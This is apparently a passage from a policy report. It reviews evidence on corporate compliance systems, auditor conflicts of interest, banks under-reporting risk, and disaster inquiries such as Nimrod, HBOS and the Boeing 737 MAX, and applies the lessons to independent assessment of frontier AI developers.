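An AI developer that picks and pays its own assessor creates the same conflict of interest as a factory in Gujarat that hires its own auditor. A government could instead assign the assessors and pay them from a fee on developers. Reassigning them every year would be expensive, however, if an assessor needs months to learn how a developer builds and tests its models. Duflo and her co-authors suggest longer assignments in such cases, as when financial auditors have to learn a client's books. Given the 4 percent difference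 for returning factory auditors, familiarity might do only modest harm, but nobody knows whether this holds for AI.

Repeat measurement would work for some of a developer's claims. If a developer reports that a model answered 31 percent of the questions on a virology test correctly, a second assessor can run the same questions on the same version of the model and check whether the original test took place before the release. Suppose a report contains 30 such claims and the second assessor checks six at random. If one claim is false, the assessor has a 20 percent chance of catching it. If five are false, the chance of catching at least one is about 70 percent.

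A bonus for accuracy would not work for the most important judgement, whether the model's remaining risk of catastrophe is acceptable. The Gujarat researchers could call an auditor inaccurate because they had a second reading from the same chimney and a legal limit. If two assessors disagree about a catastrophic risk, neither has a reference value that would prove the other wrong, and SB 53 leaves the thresholds to the developer. The bonus would therefore reward agreement with the second assessor, and the safest way to earn it would be to give the conventional answer.

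Repeat measurement helps mainly with policy-practice decoupling, where a company doesn't follow its stated policy, because rerunning a badly chosen test only reproduces its score. Even an honest AI assessor may not know how to measure the danger, whereas Gujarat's auditors could measure pollution well once they had a reason to.

Duflo and her co-authors mention an idea that could partly replace the missing reference value. In a theoretical paper, Rahman (2012) proposed that whoever hires a monitor should sometimes secretly change the conditions and check whether the monitor reports the change. A regulator could, for example, give assessors a model in which engineers had hidden a dangerous ability, and record who finds it. This would test both skill and honesty, but only for kinds of danger that someone had already thought of.

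Nobody could repeat the California study on frontier developers with catastrophes as the outcome. The study needed hundreds of firms and enough injuries to count, but there are only a few frontier developers and no series of catastrophes to compare.

Even if audits were accurate, someone would have to act on them. In the year before the Gujarat experiment, the regulator cut off utilities at about one plant in ten. SB 53 requires no audits, and its fines are a far smaller threat to a large AI developer than losing electricity is to a textile plant.

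## Statistical studies of compliance systems and self-reported risk

Researchers can rarely assign compliance systems to firms at random, as regulators can with inspections. Most studies of whether these systems work therefore compare firms that have one with firms that do not. Firms usually decide for themselves whether to adopt a system, and this self-selection can bias the results in either direction. A careful firm may adopt a system because it is careful, and would have had few accidents anyway. A firm in trouble may adopt one to placate a regulator, which can make a useful system look ineffective.

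Krawiec concluded from the research available in the early 2000s that many compliance systems were cosmetic. Several of the largest studies came later, and some are more favourable.

### Ethics programmes and half-built systems

The American sentencing guidelines reward compliance programmes on the assumption that they prevent crime. McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers (2002), in *Ethical Compliance Programs and Corporate Illegality*, tested that assumption by comparing large American companies' ethics programmes with their records of workplace safety violations. They found no sign that companies with fuller programmes broke safety law less often. Of the other factors they checked, only financial performance was clearly related to violations, with companies whose profits were declining having more of them.

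This is weak evidence against compliance systems in general. A typical ethics programme covers bribes, gifts and conflicts of interest, and training on those subjects is unlikely to lead anyone to repair a guardrail. The number of recorded violations also depends on how often inspectors visit. If companies introduced ethics programmes because they had been caught breaking the law, the comparison would hide any good the programmes did.

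A survey of Australian firms examined what their compliance systems contained. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) enforces the law on price-fixing, misleading advertising and similar conduct. In the year to mid-2004 it received 48,724 complaints and inquiries and took 20 cases to court. Because it could pursue so few cases, it encouraged firms to police themselves. It asked judges to impose larger penalties on firms without an active compliance programme, and it almost always required such a programme as a condition of settlement.

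For *Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously?* (2006), Parker and Nielsen sent a questionnaire to 2,321 of the country's largest businesses and received 999 replies. They asked 21 yes-or-no questions about specific parts of a compliance system, reasoning that it is harder to exaggerate about a particular procedure than about general commitment. The table gives some of the answers.

| Part of the system | Firms that had it |
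|---|---|
| A clearly defined system for customer complaints | 91 percent |
| A written compliance policy | 45 percent |
| Written policies to encourage and protect whistleblowers | 43 percent |
| A review of the system by an outside consultant in the past five years | 35 percent |
| Substantial compliance training for new employees | 28 percent |
| Regular compliance reports from managers | 26 percent |
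| Systematic outside audits to look for breaches | 17 percent |
| Compliance targets for individual employees | 13 percent |
| An employee disciplined for a breach in the past five years | 12 percent |

Nearly half the firms had a quarter or less of the 21 parts, and only 6 percent had more than three-quarters. Parker and Nielsen called the systems "partial, symbolic and half-hearted." Lawyers they had interviewed earlier described clients who would pay for a training session but not for an audit.

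Firms adopted the parts that helped the business or cost little, and mostly left out the parts that might uncover wrongdoing. A complaints desk helps a firm keep customers, while investigating its own price-fixing may end a profitable arrangement and create a legal problem. The figure for discipline is harder to interpret than the others, because a firm whose staff never broke the rules would also have had nobody to discipline, though Parker and Nielsen treat it as a good test of whether a system is active.

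Parker and Nielsen found that firms the ACCC had investigated in the previous six years had more extensive compliance systems in every area except complaints handling, even after allowing for size and industry. They conclude that enforcement makes firms build fuller systems. However, only 20 percent of the firms in the ACCC's enforcement records returned the questionnaire, compared with 43 percent overall. The survey would exaggerate the effect of enforcement if firms that built good systems after an investigation were more likely to reply than other investigated firms.

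Firms in the survey with more of the 21 parts of a compliance system also tended to report better day-to-day management of compliance, such as passing problems quickly to someone who could fix them. In a related analysis of the survey, Parker and Nielsen found that firms with better day-to-day management also complied better with the law. An incomplete system may therefore still do some good. But one person at each firm, often the chief executive, company secretary or finance chief, answered all the questions, and an executive with a rosy view of the firm would give favourable answers throughout.

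### Compulsory plans and voluntary certificates

Researchers can avoid self-selection by studying laws that firms must follow. In the 1990s, 14 American states required factories that used toxic chemicals to review their production processes and write plans to reduce the risk. Like the Massachusetts law described earlier, these laws did not set the targets or the methods. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the United States. Plants under the planning laws reduced their toxic releases more than other plants did, and they were also more likely to change their production to create less waste.

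Bennear's study is the closest test of meta-regulation among the large-sample studies, because it measured pollution under laws that required only planning. The plants had not volunteered, but their states had chosen to pass the laws, and such states may also inspect more often or have residents who complain more. Bennear compared changes at plants, which removes the effect of any constant differences between states, but another reform introduced at about the same time could still explain part of the result.

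The plants also reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on how well regulators can verify the figures. A factory that measures its waste properly for the first time may find more than it had reported, in which case Bennear's result understates the improvement. A factory under pressure to show progress may instead choose an estimation method that gives a lower figure.

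Certification is the more common form of outside check. OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing workplace health and safety, since replaced by ISO 45001. To be certified, a workplace had to show an auditor that it had certain procedures, but did not have to reach any particular injury rate. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The study covered roughly 300 certified workplaces, according to *Prioritizing people*, a report by the certifier BSI.

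Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. To separate this self-selection from the effect of certification, Viswanathan and her co-authors matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. Suppose that cases at a certified factory fall from 10 a year to 7.2, while cases at its match fall from 12 to 10.8. The match improved by 10 percent, so without certification the first factory would probably have had 9 cases. It had 7.2, which is 20 percent fewer. The researchers estimated that certification reduced all injuries and illnesses by about 20 percent, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24 percent.

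Matching only accounts for differences that appear in the data. If a new plant manager replaces dangerous machinery and applies for a certificate in the same year, the certificate's estimated effect will include the effect of the new machinery. The injury figures also come from employers, so better record-keeping could hide some of the improvement, as it can after a safety inspection, while a bonus for low injury numbers could discourage workers from reporting injuries and make safety appear to improve when it hasn't. According to Bureau Veritas, itself a certifier, in *Harvard study shows health safety management systems make safer workplace*, the certifiers' association supplied the certification records. The association had an interest in the result but no control over the government's injury data.

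Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014) reported a similar result in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*. Safety, sales growth, labour productivity and profitability all improved after certification at 211 listed American manufacturers. The gains were larger where operations were more complex and more tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one step spreads quickly to the next. The higher profitability makes the safety result easier to believe, because a firm has reason to maintain a system that pays for itself. But the rise in profitability could also mean that firms sought certification when business was already going well.

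Earlier evidence was weaker. *Characteristics of successful safety programmes*, a chapter in a safety management textbook, summarises a 2007 systematic review by Robson and colleagues. Six of the seven studies they found of voluntary safety management systems reported some improvement, but the reviewers doubted the methods of all but one. Some of the researchers seemed to be advocates of the systems, and the participating firms had volunteered. Nine studies of compulsory systems also showed improvements, but the reviewers had reservations about those methods too. They concluded that the evidence was too weak to recommend for or against any particular system.

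The later studies make it fairly likely that compliance systems reduce ordinary injuries and pollution on average, though probably modestly. Preventing these harms often saves the firm money.

### Same certificate, different system

An average is a poor guide to any one firm. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) examined plants certified under ISO 14001, an environmental standard that, like OHSAS 18001, requires a management system, and that sets no limit on pollution. Plants that had implemented the standard well had better environmental performance than those that had implemented it badly. All of them had a certificate, so a customer who saw only the certificate could not have told them apart.

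Good managers could explain part of the difference, since they might implement a standard thoroughly and also run a cleaner plant for unrelated reasons. Even so, the study shows that plants whose systems did little still passed certification audits, which should catch this kind of policy-practice decoupling. Some audits may even contribute to it. The textbook chapter cites an Australian review that blamed badly used audit tools for faults in the design of safety systems. It also cites a later researcher who warned that a system can hide problems when staff are diverted from solving them to maintaining the system.

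Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had told the Environmental Protection Agency that they would look for their own violations, disclose them and correct them. These facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a poor record of compliance were less likely to follow through.

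This need not conflict with the Australian finding that investigations lead to fuller systems, because Parker and Nielsen counted the parts of a system, whereas Short and Toffel examined what happened after the promise. A firm under investigation has good reason to buy a manual and appoint a compliance officer, but whether anyone uses the manual a few years later may depend more on whether inspectors keep coming back. Firms that promise under threat may also differ from those that volunteer, so the timing of the threat does not prove what caused the difference in their later behavior.

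Frontier developers meet one of these conditions better than the other. Several published safety frameworks before any law required it, but California's law does not provide for regular inspections to check whether developers follow their frameworks.

*The Ethics "Fix"*, by the research network Ethical Systems, describes a 2014 study in which Ann Tenbrunsel and her colleagues surveyed 974 employees of for-profit organisations. Formal measures such as ethics training and advice hotlines were associated with less deception only where employees faced strong informal pressure to break the rules, and made little difference where colleagues already expected honesty. A study that mixes both kinds of workplace could therefore find almost no average effect, even if the measures help where that pressure is strongest.

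Parker and Nielsen argue that courts can tell a symbolic compliance system from a real one, at least after something has gone wrong. In one Australian case, executives of the mortgage lender Wizard gave the impression that the company had a formal compliance programme and a full-time officer to supervise it. Cross-examination revealed that the officer also covered privacy and consumer credit law, and that the new legal check on television advertisements was essentially one that should already have existed. The company never showed the court the document that supposedly contained the programme.

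In another case, which involved a cartel of fire-protection companies in Queensland, company lawyers held training sessions on competition law in 1995. At one company, none of the three managers implicated in the cartel attended any training while they were taking part in it. At another, one manager missed the session and kept going to the cartel's meetings until May 1997, and the implicated managers who attended did not tell the lawyer what they had been doing. Neither company made sure that all its managers attended. Comparing an attendance list with a list of the managers most likely to talk to competitors would have revealed the absences, but it would not have identified the managers who attended and said nothing about the cartel.

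Krawiec's objection remains strong for systems that have not yet failed. Parker and Nielsen accept that regulators are more likely to be fooled when they must judge a programme in advance or rely on someone else's review. Both Australian cases already had a known violation to work backwards from.

### When a bank's own estimate sets its costs

A risk assessment can cost a firm much more than a working complaints desk, because the firm may have to act on the results. *Systematic Management of Occupational Health and Safety* (Bluff, 2003) describes a proposed American rule that would have made employers assess workplace hazards. One of the main obstacles was that employers would lose the legal defence that they had not known about a hazard.

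Banks provide the best data on this problem. A bank must finance part of its lending with its shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Shareholders generally want the bank to hold less capital, because the same profit then gives them a higher return. Under older international rules, a bank that lent €100 million to a company needed €8 million of capital, however safe the company was. The Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks estimate the risk with their own models if the supervisor approved them.

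The central estimate is the probability that the borrower will default within a year. Regulators supply a formula that converts this probability into the share of similar borrowers that would default in an extremely bad year, the worst in a thousand. In the simpler version of the rules, the bank assumes that it loses 45 percent of an ordinary corporate loan when the borrower defaults. The capital requirement is then

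loan × 0.45 × (default rate in the extremely bad year − estimated probability of default) × adjustment for the length of the loan.

The formula subtracts the estimated probability because the bank should already cover its expected losses by other means. For a large company's loan with two and a half years left to run, the formula gives these results.

| Bank's estimate of default within a year | Default rate in the extremely bad year | Capital for a €100 million loan |
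|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 19.0 percent | €9.2 million |
| 1 percent | 14.0 percent | €7.4 million |
| 0.5 percent | 9.8 percent | €5.6 million |
| 0.25 percent | 6.4 percent | €4.0 million |

A bank that halves its estimate of a borrower's one-year default probability from 1 percent to 0.5 percent reduces the capital it needs for the loan by a quarter. If the borrower doesn't default that year, the outcome doesn't show which estimate was right, because a borrower with either probability would almost certainly have avoided default. A supervisor would have to examine hundreds or thousands of loans to detect a bias in the bank's estimates.

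Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied German loan records in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022). German banks had moved their loans to model-based regulation in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the old and new rules. Under the new rules, banks systematically under-reported risk, and those with more to gain under-reported it more. An earlier version of the paper put the reported default probabilities 0.5 to 1 percentage point below actual default rates, a large gap given that even a 2 percent estimate means a fairly risky borrower.

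An honest model can also underestimate later losses, especially if a bank built it on data from good years and a financial crisis followed. But in the earlier version, the researchers found that banks charged higher interest on the loans they had made under the models, even though they reported lower risk for those loans. A bank that believed its low estimates would have had little reason to charge more, so the lenders probably knew that the loans were risky.

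*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) studied banks' trading in shares, bonds and other assets. Each bank reported a daily trading loss that it expected to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Its capital requirement for this trading was roughly three times that figure, scaled up to a longer period. Supervisors counted the days when losses exceeded the reported figure, called exceptions. A bank that estimated its risk accurately should have two or three exceptions in a year of 250 trading days. Up to four exceptions left the multiplier at 3, but a fifth raised it to 3.4, and it reached 4 at ten.

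These rules leave room for a bank to understate its risk slightly. Suppose a bank reports 10 percent less risk than it has. If its daily results follow a bell curve, it can expect four or five exceptions a year. With four, its capital requirement is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 times the true figure, a tenth less than under accurate reporting. With five, the requirement rises to 0.9 × 3.4 = 3.06 times the true figure, slightly more than under accurate reporting. But the saving begins immediately, while the exceptions take months to accumulate, and a bank that is short of capital today may give little weight to a higher multiplier next year.

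Begley and his co-authors found that when a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded the reported level more often in the following quarter. The pattern was strongest at banks with large trading businesses and when the whole financial system was under stress. Sudden market turbulence could explain some of this pattern without dishonesty, because it causes unexpected losses and reduces capital at the same time. They therefore also used the jump in the penalty, which changes how much a bank gains from under-reporting. Again, they found more under-reporting where the gain was larger.

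*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compared different banks' risk estimates for the same borrower, so it did not have to wait for losses. Large American loans often come from a group of banks, each of which makes its own estimate. If one bank reports a 1 percent chance of default and another 0.5 percent, the difference cannot come from the borrower. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk than others in the group, and a bank's estimates moved with its capital over time. The effect was larger for big, risky loans and for borrowers that were hard for outsiders to assess. Estimates from banks with less capital also explained less of the variation in loan prices, which suggests that they contained less information.

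The lower risk estimates are suspicious because they came so often from the banks that most needed them. Disagreement alone would not be suspicious, since honest banks can disagree about a borrower. The pollution readings in Gujarat that clustered just below the legal limit are similar evidence, because in both cases the errors in the figures favoured the party reporting them.

A frontier developer with a safety framework, like a bank, has an incentive to under-report risk. If its tests show that a model has reached a dangerous threshold, it may have to pay for stronger security or delay the release. German banks under-reported risk even though a supervisor had approved their risk models, and in California no official approves a frontier developer's tests. Most of the methods used to study banks' reporting need a long record of estimates and later losses, which does not exist for AI catastrophes.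 Comparing different banks' risk estimates for the same loan would be the easiest method to adapt, because several assessors can test the same AI model without waiting for anyone to be harmed.

Banking regulators also decided to rely less on banks' own risk estimates. Under reforms agreed in 2017, a bank's overall capital requirement cannot fall below 72.5 percent of what the standard approach would require, whatever the results of its own models. The equivalent for AI would be a minimum level of security for every frontier model, including those the developer judges harmless after testing.

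### How both sets of results can be right

The favourable studies report averages, and an average can be positive even if many systems do nothing. Suppose that two-thirds of certified workplaces reduce injuries by 30 percent and the other third only produce paperwork. The average reduction is then 20 percent, the same as Viswanathan and her co-authors found. It would also be 20 percent if every workplace reduced injuries by 20 percent. Aravind and Christmann's results make a mixture more plausible, but the share of symbolic systems could be well above or below a third.

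A certificate associated with fewer injuries on average is useful to a company that buys parts from hundreds of factories, even if a third of the certificates are meaningless. The average is much less useful to an official who has to judge one of the few companies that train frontier models.

Bennear and Viswanathan's team asked whether pollution or injuries fell, whereas the banking researchers asked whether firms reported their risks accurately. A firm can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The German banks seem to have assessed their borrowers competently, since they charged the riskier ones more, while giving the supervisor lower risk figures. A supervisor who asked only whether a bank had a working system for measuring risk would have been correctly told that it did, without learning that the reported figures were too low.

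## Field studies and disaster inquiries: what decoupling looks like from inside

A bank's records may show that it reported less risk than it charged borrowers for, but they rarely show who approved the lower figure or why nobody objected. To find out why staff ignore a safety system, or obey it without effect, researchers have interviewed them. Official disaster inquiries can often go further because they can obtain internal emails and question witnesses.

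### Thirteen Australian mines

The fatality rate for Australian mine workers is more than twice the national average. In *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation*, Gunningham and Sinclair (2009) studied 13 mines belonging to two companies, which they call Minerals Inc and Coal Company. They chose the mines together with the companies, aiming to include both good and bad performers. They spent two days at each mine and held 151 private interviews across the mines, split about evenly between managers and other employees. They also interviewed 12 people at corporate level, including chief executives.

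Head office at Minerals Inc took safety seriously. About seven years earlier, after disappointing results, it had introduced standards for every mine, backed by audits, a shared database and a programme for observing how people worked. Recorded incidents fell steadily, and some mines won industry awards. But Gunningham and Sinclair combined five years of injury figures and audit scores for five of the mines and found that the best performed about twice as well as the worst, even though all five had the same standards and audits.

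At the three low-ranked mines, unlike the two high-ranked ones, workers deeply distrusted their managers' motives and competence. They were less willing to report incidents because they feared they might "get nailed for something", and some thought the procedures existed to protect managers. Older miners told younger ones about past betrayals by managers, so workers were suspicious even of a new manager with a sincere safety programme. These mines also had the highest turnover of managers.

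Underground, the system depended on deputies, the lowest rank of management, who supervised the crews. Senior managers rarely saw the night shift, so they relied on deputies to apply the rules and report what happened. Deputies came from the crews and still spent almost the whole working day with them. A deputy who enforced an unpopular rule could lose his friends, and one who put safety ahead of production could get a reprimand from his supervisor, so many found it safer to avoid the system as much as they could.

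Middle managers at the low-ranked mines often regarded the system as paper shuffling that took time away from production. They let overdue safety actions pile up, and some refused to report the backlog because they saw the reports as a way for senior management to control them.

At Coal Company, by contrast, many mine managers doubted that head office had the skill or commitment to set common safety standards. Head office had left each mine to manage its own safety until new regulations, a trend towards prosecuting individual managers and the example of competitors pushed it to set such standards. One corporate leader admitted to the researchers that he had no aptitude for safety management systems and quickly lost interest in the charts.

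One mine required workers to fill in a hazard analysis card at the start of every shift and before every new job. Many workers said that managers had not given them adequate training or time for this, and would be angry if they stopped work to do it. Miners readily admitted that it was common to take a week's worth of cards home and fill them in ahead. An auditor who counted the cards would have found a complete set even when miners had written them before seeing the conditions they were meant to assess. Gunningham and Sinclair call this kind of box-ticking ritualism.

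Workers at the best mines believed their managers. One manager was willing to shut down his mine, at great expense, to deal with a safety problem, and he followed up every complaint. Workers at several mines said they could accept a refusal if somebody had investigated their complaint and told them the result. At another mine, managers involved a respected group of miners early in planning a safety observation programme. Miners usually resist such programmes because they see them as a way of blaming workers, but this group came to see the programme as its own, and people at the mine adopted it enthusiastically.

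Head office relied mainly on audits, surveillance and holding managers to account. Gunningham and Sinclair argue that these tools can deepen mistrust and encourage more ritual, which is consistent with Power's account of staff who adapt their work to the audit. They also reject giving the mines less discretion, because the mines differ too much for detailed central rules. The hazard card is another reason to doubt that less discretion would have helped, since it was already a precise rule and miners could satisfy it at the kitchen table.

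The study is less clear about cause and effect. Mistrust may lead to accidents, but a serious accident also gives workers good reason to distrust their managers. The ranking also relied partly on the company's own audits, in which a mine may do well because its paperwork is good, though senior managers broadly agreed on which mines were best and worst. Even so, the interviews explain how plants with the same certificate can perform so differently. A regulator who met only the executives of Minerals Inc would have found sincere people with good standards and regular audits, and would have learned little about the worst mines.

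### Inspectors who check for a system

Public inspectors have had similar difficulties. Since 1992, Norway has required firms to run a systematic programme of "internal control" for health and safety. By 1999, about half of Norwegian enterprises had adopted one in some form, but putting the written procedures into practice remained a major problem. Australian governments mostly combined broad legal duties with persuasion, and paper compliance was common there too. Some small builders in Queensland, for example, completed their mandatory safety plans by ticking boxes.

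Inspectors in both countries found it easier to establish that a system existed than to judge its quality. Norway had around 250 inspectors for 240,000 enterprises, and in 2000 they visited about one enterprise in sixteen.

An explosion at Esso's gas plant at Longford, in the Australian state of Victoria, killed two workers in 1998. Because Esso insured itself against workers' injury claims, it had to meet a government standard for safety management. Its elaborate safety management system, derived from its American parent company, did not mention how the company organised work or what workers could contribute. Esso implied that an operator's mistake had caused the explosion, but a Royal Commission found that these gaps had contributed significantly. Government inspections had not identified them.

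Private safety audits may concentrate on documents for similar reasons. In *Audit masquerade*, Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae examined 327 corrective actions, the changes auditors request when they find a problem. Hutchinson discussed the work on the podcast The Safety of Work, whose notes describe a weak connection between audits and physical improvements in safety. Suppose an auditor sees forklifts driving close to a footpath. She could ask the site to install a barrier or to update its traffic plan. Updating the plan costs less and is easier to verify at the next audit, but the forklifts may keep driving close to the footpath.

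Hutchinson calls this a silent failure, because the audit ends with every action closed and managers feel reassured. A corrected document can still help, for instance if the old one listed the wrong valve to isolate. A count of what auditors request doesn't measure injuries, and Hutchinson's answer to whether audits improve safety is "Possibly, but it depends."

### Ethics staff without authority

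The fieldwork closest to AI development covers fairness and similar concerns much more than catastrophe. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom had worked on putting AI ethics into practice at technology companies. The companies had from about 6,000 to hundreds of thousands of employees.

Few colleagues opposed the ethics staff openly. Product teams tended to say they would be happy to help, then explain that they had a launch to get to. Most ethics staff had no authority to require changes before a launch. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would support them if it meant getting in the way of someone's product. Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, when changing it was difficult or impossible.

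Companies also rewarded staff for meeting measurable targets, such as revenue or monthly users. One intern had to look for evidence that harm caused by his company's platform would eventually cost more than slowing the platform down. He never saw strong enough evidence, and the company did not ask for comparable proof that carrying on was safe. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Frequent reorganisations were particularly damaging to ethics staff, who relied on personal relationships because they had no formal authority.

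Some of them succeeded anyway. One rarely used the words "ethics" or "fairness" with product teams and offered instead to help them make a better product. This works when making a product fairer also makes it better, as when fixing a speech recogniser that fails for people with certain accents. It would be much less useful for a danger that customers never notice.

People outside the ethics teams could be unaware that anything was missing. A director at one large company told the researchers that he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that ethical problems rarely came up, because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also asked ten product managers at big technology firms whether their companies had a responsible AI team. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of such a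 team.

The interviews cannot show how common these problems are. Ali and her co-authors contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Frustrated employees may have been more willing to talk, while the most secretive companies may hardly appear in the sample. A few interviewees described, and mostly liked, a more formal process in which every project began with an impact assessment and sensitive projects went to a committee for approval.

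A mandatory review could help the ethics staff even though more formal control often produced more ritual in the mining study. The ethics staff met a fair amount of goodwill but lacked the power to hold anyone to it, and a mandatory review could give them that power. The miners already had plenty of procedures and did not trust the people who imposed them, so another form would not have helped.

### What three inquiries found

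On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably touched a very hot air pipe. The British government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), was especially critical of the aircraft's safety case, which had been the best opportunity to discover the danger. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the safety case between 2001 and 2005 for the Ministry of Defence team in charge of the Nimrod.

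Haddon-Cave concluded that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for about thirty years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork. In 2004 BAE Systems presented its work as complete, although about 40 percent of the hazards it had identified were still open and about 30 percent were unclassified. It did not tell its customer how many remained. The ministry's team later classified the fire hazard as tolerable. QinetiQ, which was supposed to give independent advice, supported the work without reading BAE's reports.

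An engineer asked to explain why an aircraft is safe will look for reassuring facts, such as thirty years of flying, but one asked what could set it on fire has to trace the fuel pipes and find out what runs next to them. The Nimrod's safety case was meant to test whether the aircraft was safe, and the people who accepted it already assumed that it was. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" and keeping them short enough for people to use.

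The British bank HBOS had a risk function that was supposed to challenge the business but was too weak to do it. HBOS came close to collapse in 2008 and survived through a takeover by Lloyds and a large injection of public money. Its corporate lending division alone lost about £25 billion on its loans between 2008 and 2011, roughly a fifth of their value. *An accident waiting to happen* (2013), the report by the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, described the risk function as a cardinal weakness of the bank.

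HBOS gave most of the responsibility for controlling risk to the same divisions that made the loans. The central risk function had low status, and the commission found that successive group risk directors lacked experience of running one. A director in that position can write an accurate report on the bank's property lending and still have no way to slow it down. The commission also criticised the regulator's supervisors for concentrating on the new Basel II rules and neglecting the quality of the bank's loans.

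Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes a faulty sensor activated software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the 737 MAX but delegated much of the work to authorised representatives, Boeing employees who check designs on the regulator's behalf. The *Final Committee Report* on the 737 MAX (2020), prepared by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, examines how this delegation worked.

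In 2016, while the MAX was being certified, Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives, and a whistleblower later gave the committee the results. Of those who responded, 39 percent had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 percent were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The survey does not prove that pressure changed a particular decision about the MAX, but it was carried out two years before the first crash, and the respondents were Boeing's own employees, who had little to gain by inventing a problem.

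Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations. If they were right, the MAX is a case of means-ends decoupling. Delegation has advantages, because Boeing's engineers understand its aircraft better than most officials can. Congress kept delegation, but a law passed in December 2020 gave the FAA more say over the choice of representatives and prohibited the company from interfering with their work.

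### How a business captures its risk function

A risk function is captured when its staff stop raising objections they believe in, or never learn enough to have any. Losing an argument is not enough to show capture, because every business takes some risks, and a chief executive may hear a warning, understand it and reasonably decide to proceed. The cases suggest several ways capture happens.

One is the reporting line. Under an older American system, the FAA appointed the company engineers who acted on its behalf, and they dealt with it directly. Under the system Boeing used for the MAX, the company selected these representatives, and they reported to Boeing managers. An engineer who doubted a design therefore had to raise the concern first with people whose employer needed the design approved. At HBOS, the divisions that profited from lending also had most of the control over its risks.

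Careers and pay can have the same effect without any instruction from above. The parliamentary commission found that HBOS's group risk directors knew their hopes of promotion lay elsewhere in the bank. A risk director who expects to run a lending division in two years has a reason not to offend its managers now. In the technology companies, launches and product metrics counted more towards promotion than careful ethics work. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to be the one who had to stop a launch or blow the whistle, with no protection.

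Paul Moore, the former head of regulatory risk at HBOS, told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that he had lost his job after warning that the bank was growing too fast. HBOS denied this and cited an investigation by KPMG, which had not upheld his claims. KPMG was also the bank's auditor, so the investigation had a conflict of interest much like the one in Gujarat. The conflict does not prove Moore right, and an outsider with only the two accounts may never be able to settle such a dispute.

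A risk function also needs information, which the business usually controls. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. According to the House committee, several authorised representatives knew about the test, but the FAA did not. In the mines, one manager complained that middle managers kept information to themselves because they believed it gave them power.

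The business can also have its risk function work on the wrong question. In 2013, Boeing staff discussed presenting MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because a new function might require more certification work and pilot training. One of the company's authorised representatives agreed. A reviewer who reads a description of a minor modification can examine it conscientiously and still miss the danger. Late consultation has a similar effect in technology companies. If an ethics team first sees a product after the model has been trained, it can suggest a warning label or a filter, but it is usually too late to ask whether the product should use AI at all.

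Capture is hardest to trace when safety staff are overruled and nobody records it. Several mine deputies described the humiliation of being reprimanded by a supervisor after making a safety decision that reduced production. One said he would not let that happen again. His next shift would look normal on paper, because he would avoid making any decision that might be overruled. Some product teams likewise told ethics staff that they accepted a criticism but would not act on it. Unless someone records the objection, the reply and who decided, a later reviewer may find that the risk staff approved everything and conclude that there was little to object to.

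These routes reinforce one another. A risk director with a strong formal position can do little without information, and one with full information may stay quiet if speaking up would end her career. It is therefore hard to repair a risk function by changing only one feature. AI companies also have risk staff and safety boards, but evidence about their independence comes mostly from former employees and outside reviewers.

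### Hindsight and the missing comparison

Disaster inquiries examine only organisations that had a disaster, so they don't show whether other organisations had the same faults. If most banks that survived also had weak risk functions, the weakness at HBOS would explain much less about its failure than it seems to.

Suppose that 70 of 100 companies have weak risk functions, and that ten of the 100 suffer a disaster. If a weak risk function has no effect on the chance of disaster, about seven of the ten inquiries will still find one, and each may reasonably criticise it. If it doubles the chance, about eight will. Nobody could tell these situations apart by reading ten inquiry reports, let alone three.

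Investigators also know the outcome, so a vague note about hot pipes looks like a warning after a fire, even though it may have been one of a hundred similar notes at the time. Hutchinson has studied how accident investigations explain audit failures, and according to the notes to his podcast interview, counterfactual reasoning often distorts accounts written after an accident. It is easy to claim that a better audit would have prevented a particular explosion, but the claim is usually impossible to test.

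Some of the evidence in these inquiries is less vulnerable to hindsight because it existed before the disaster. BAE's unfinished list of hazards dates from two years before the fire, and Boeing's survey also came before the disaster. An independent adviser who has not read the reports has done a poor job whether or not the aircraft later crashes. Such evidence can show that a safeguard was not working at the time, but not that a working one would have prevented the disaster, or how many other organisations have the same defects and have avoided disaster by luck.

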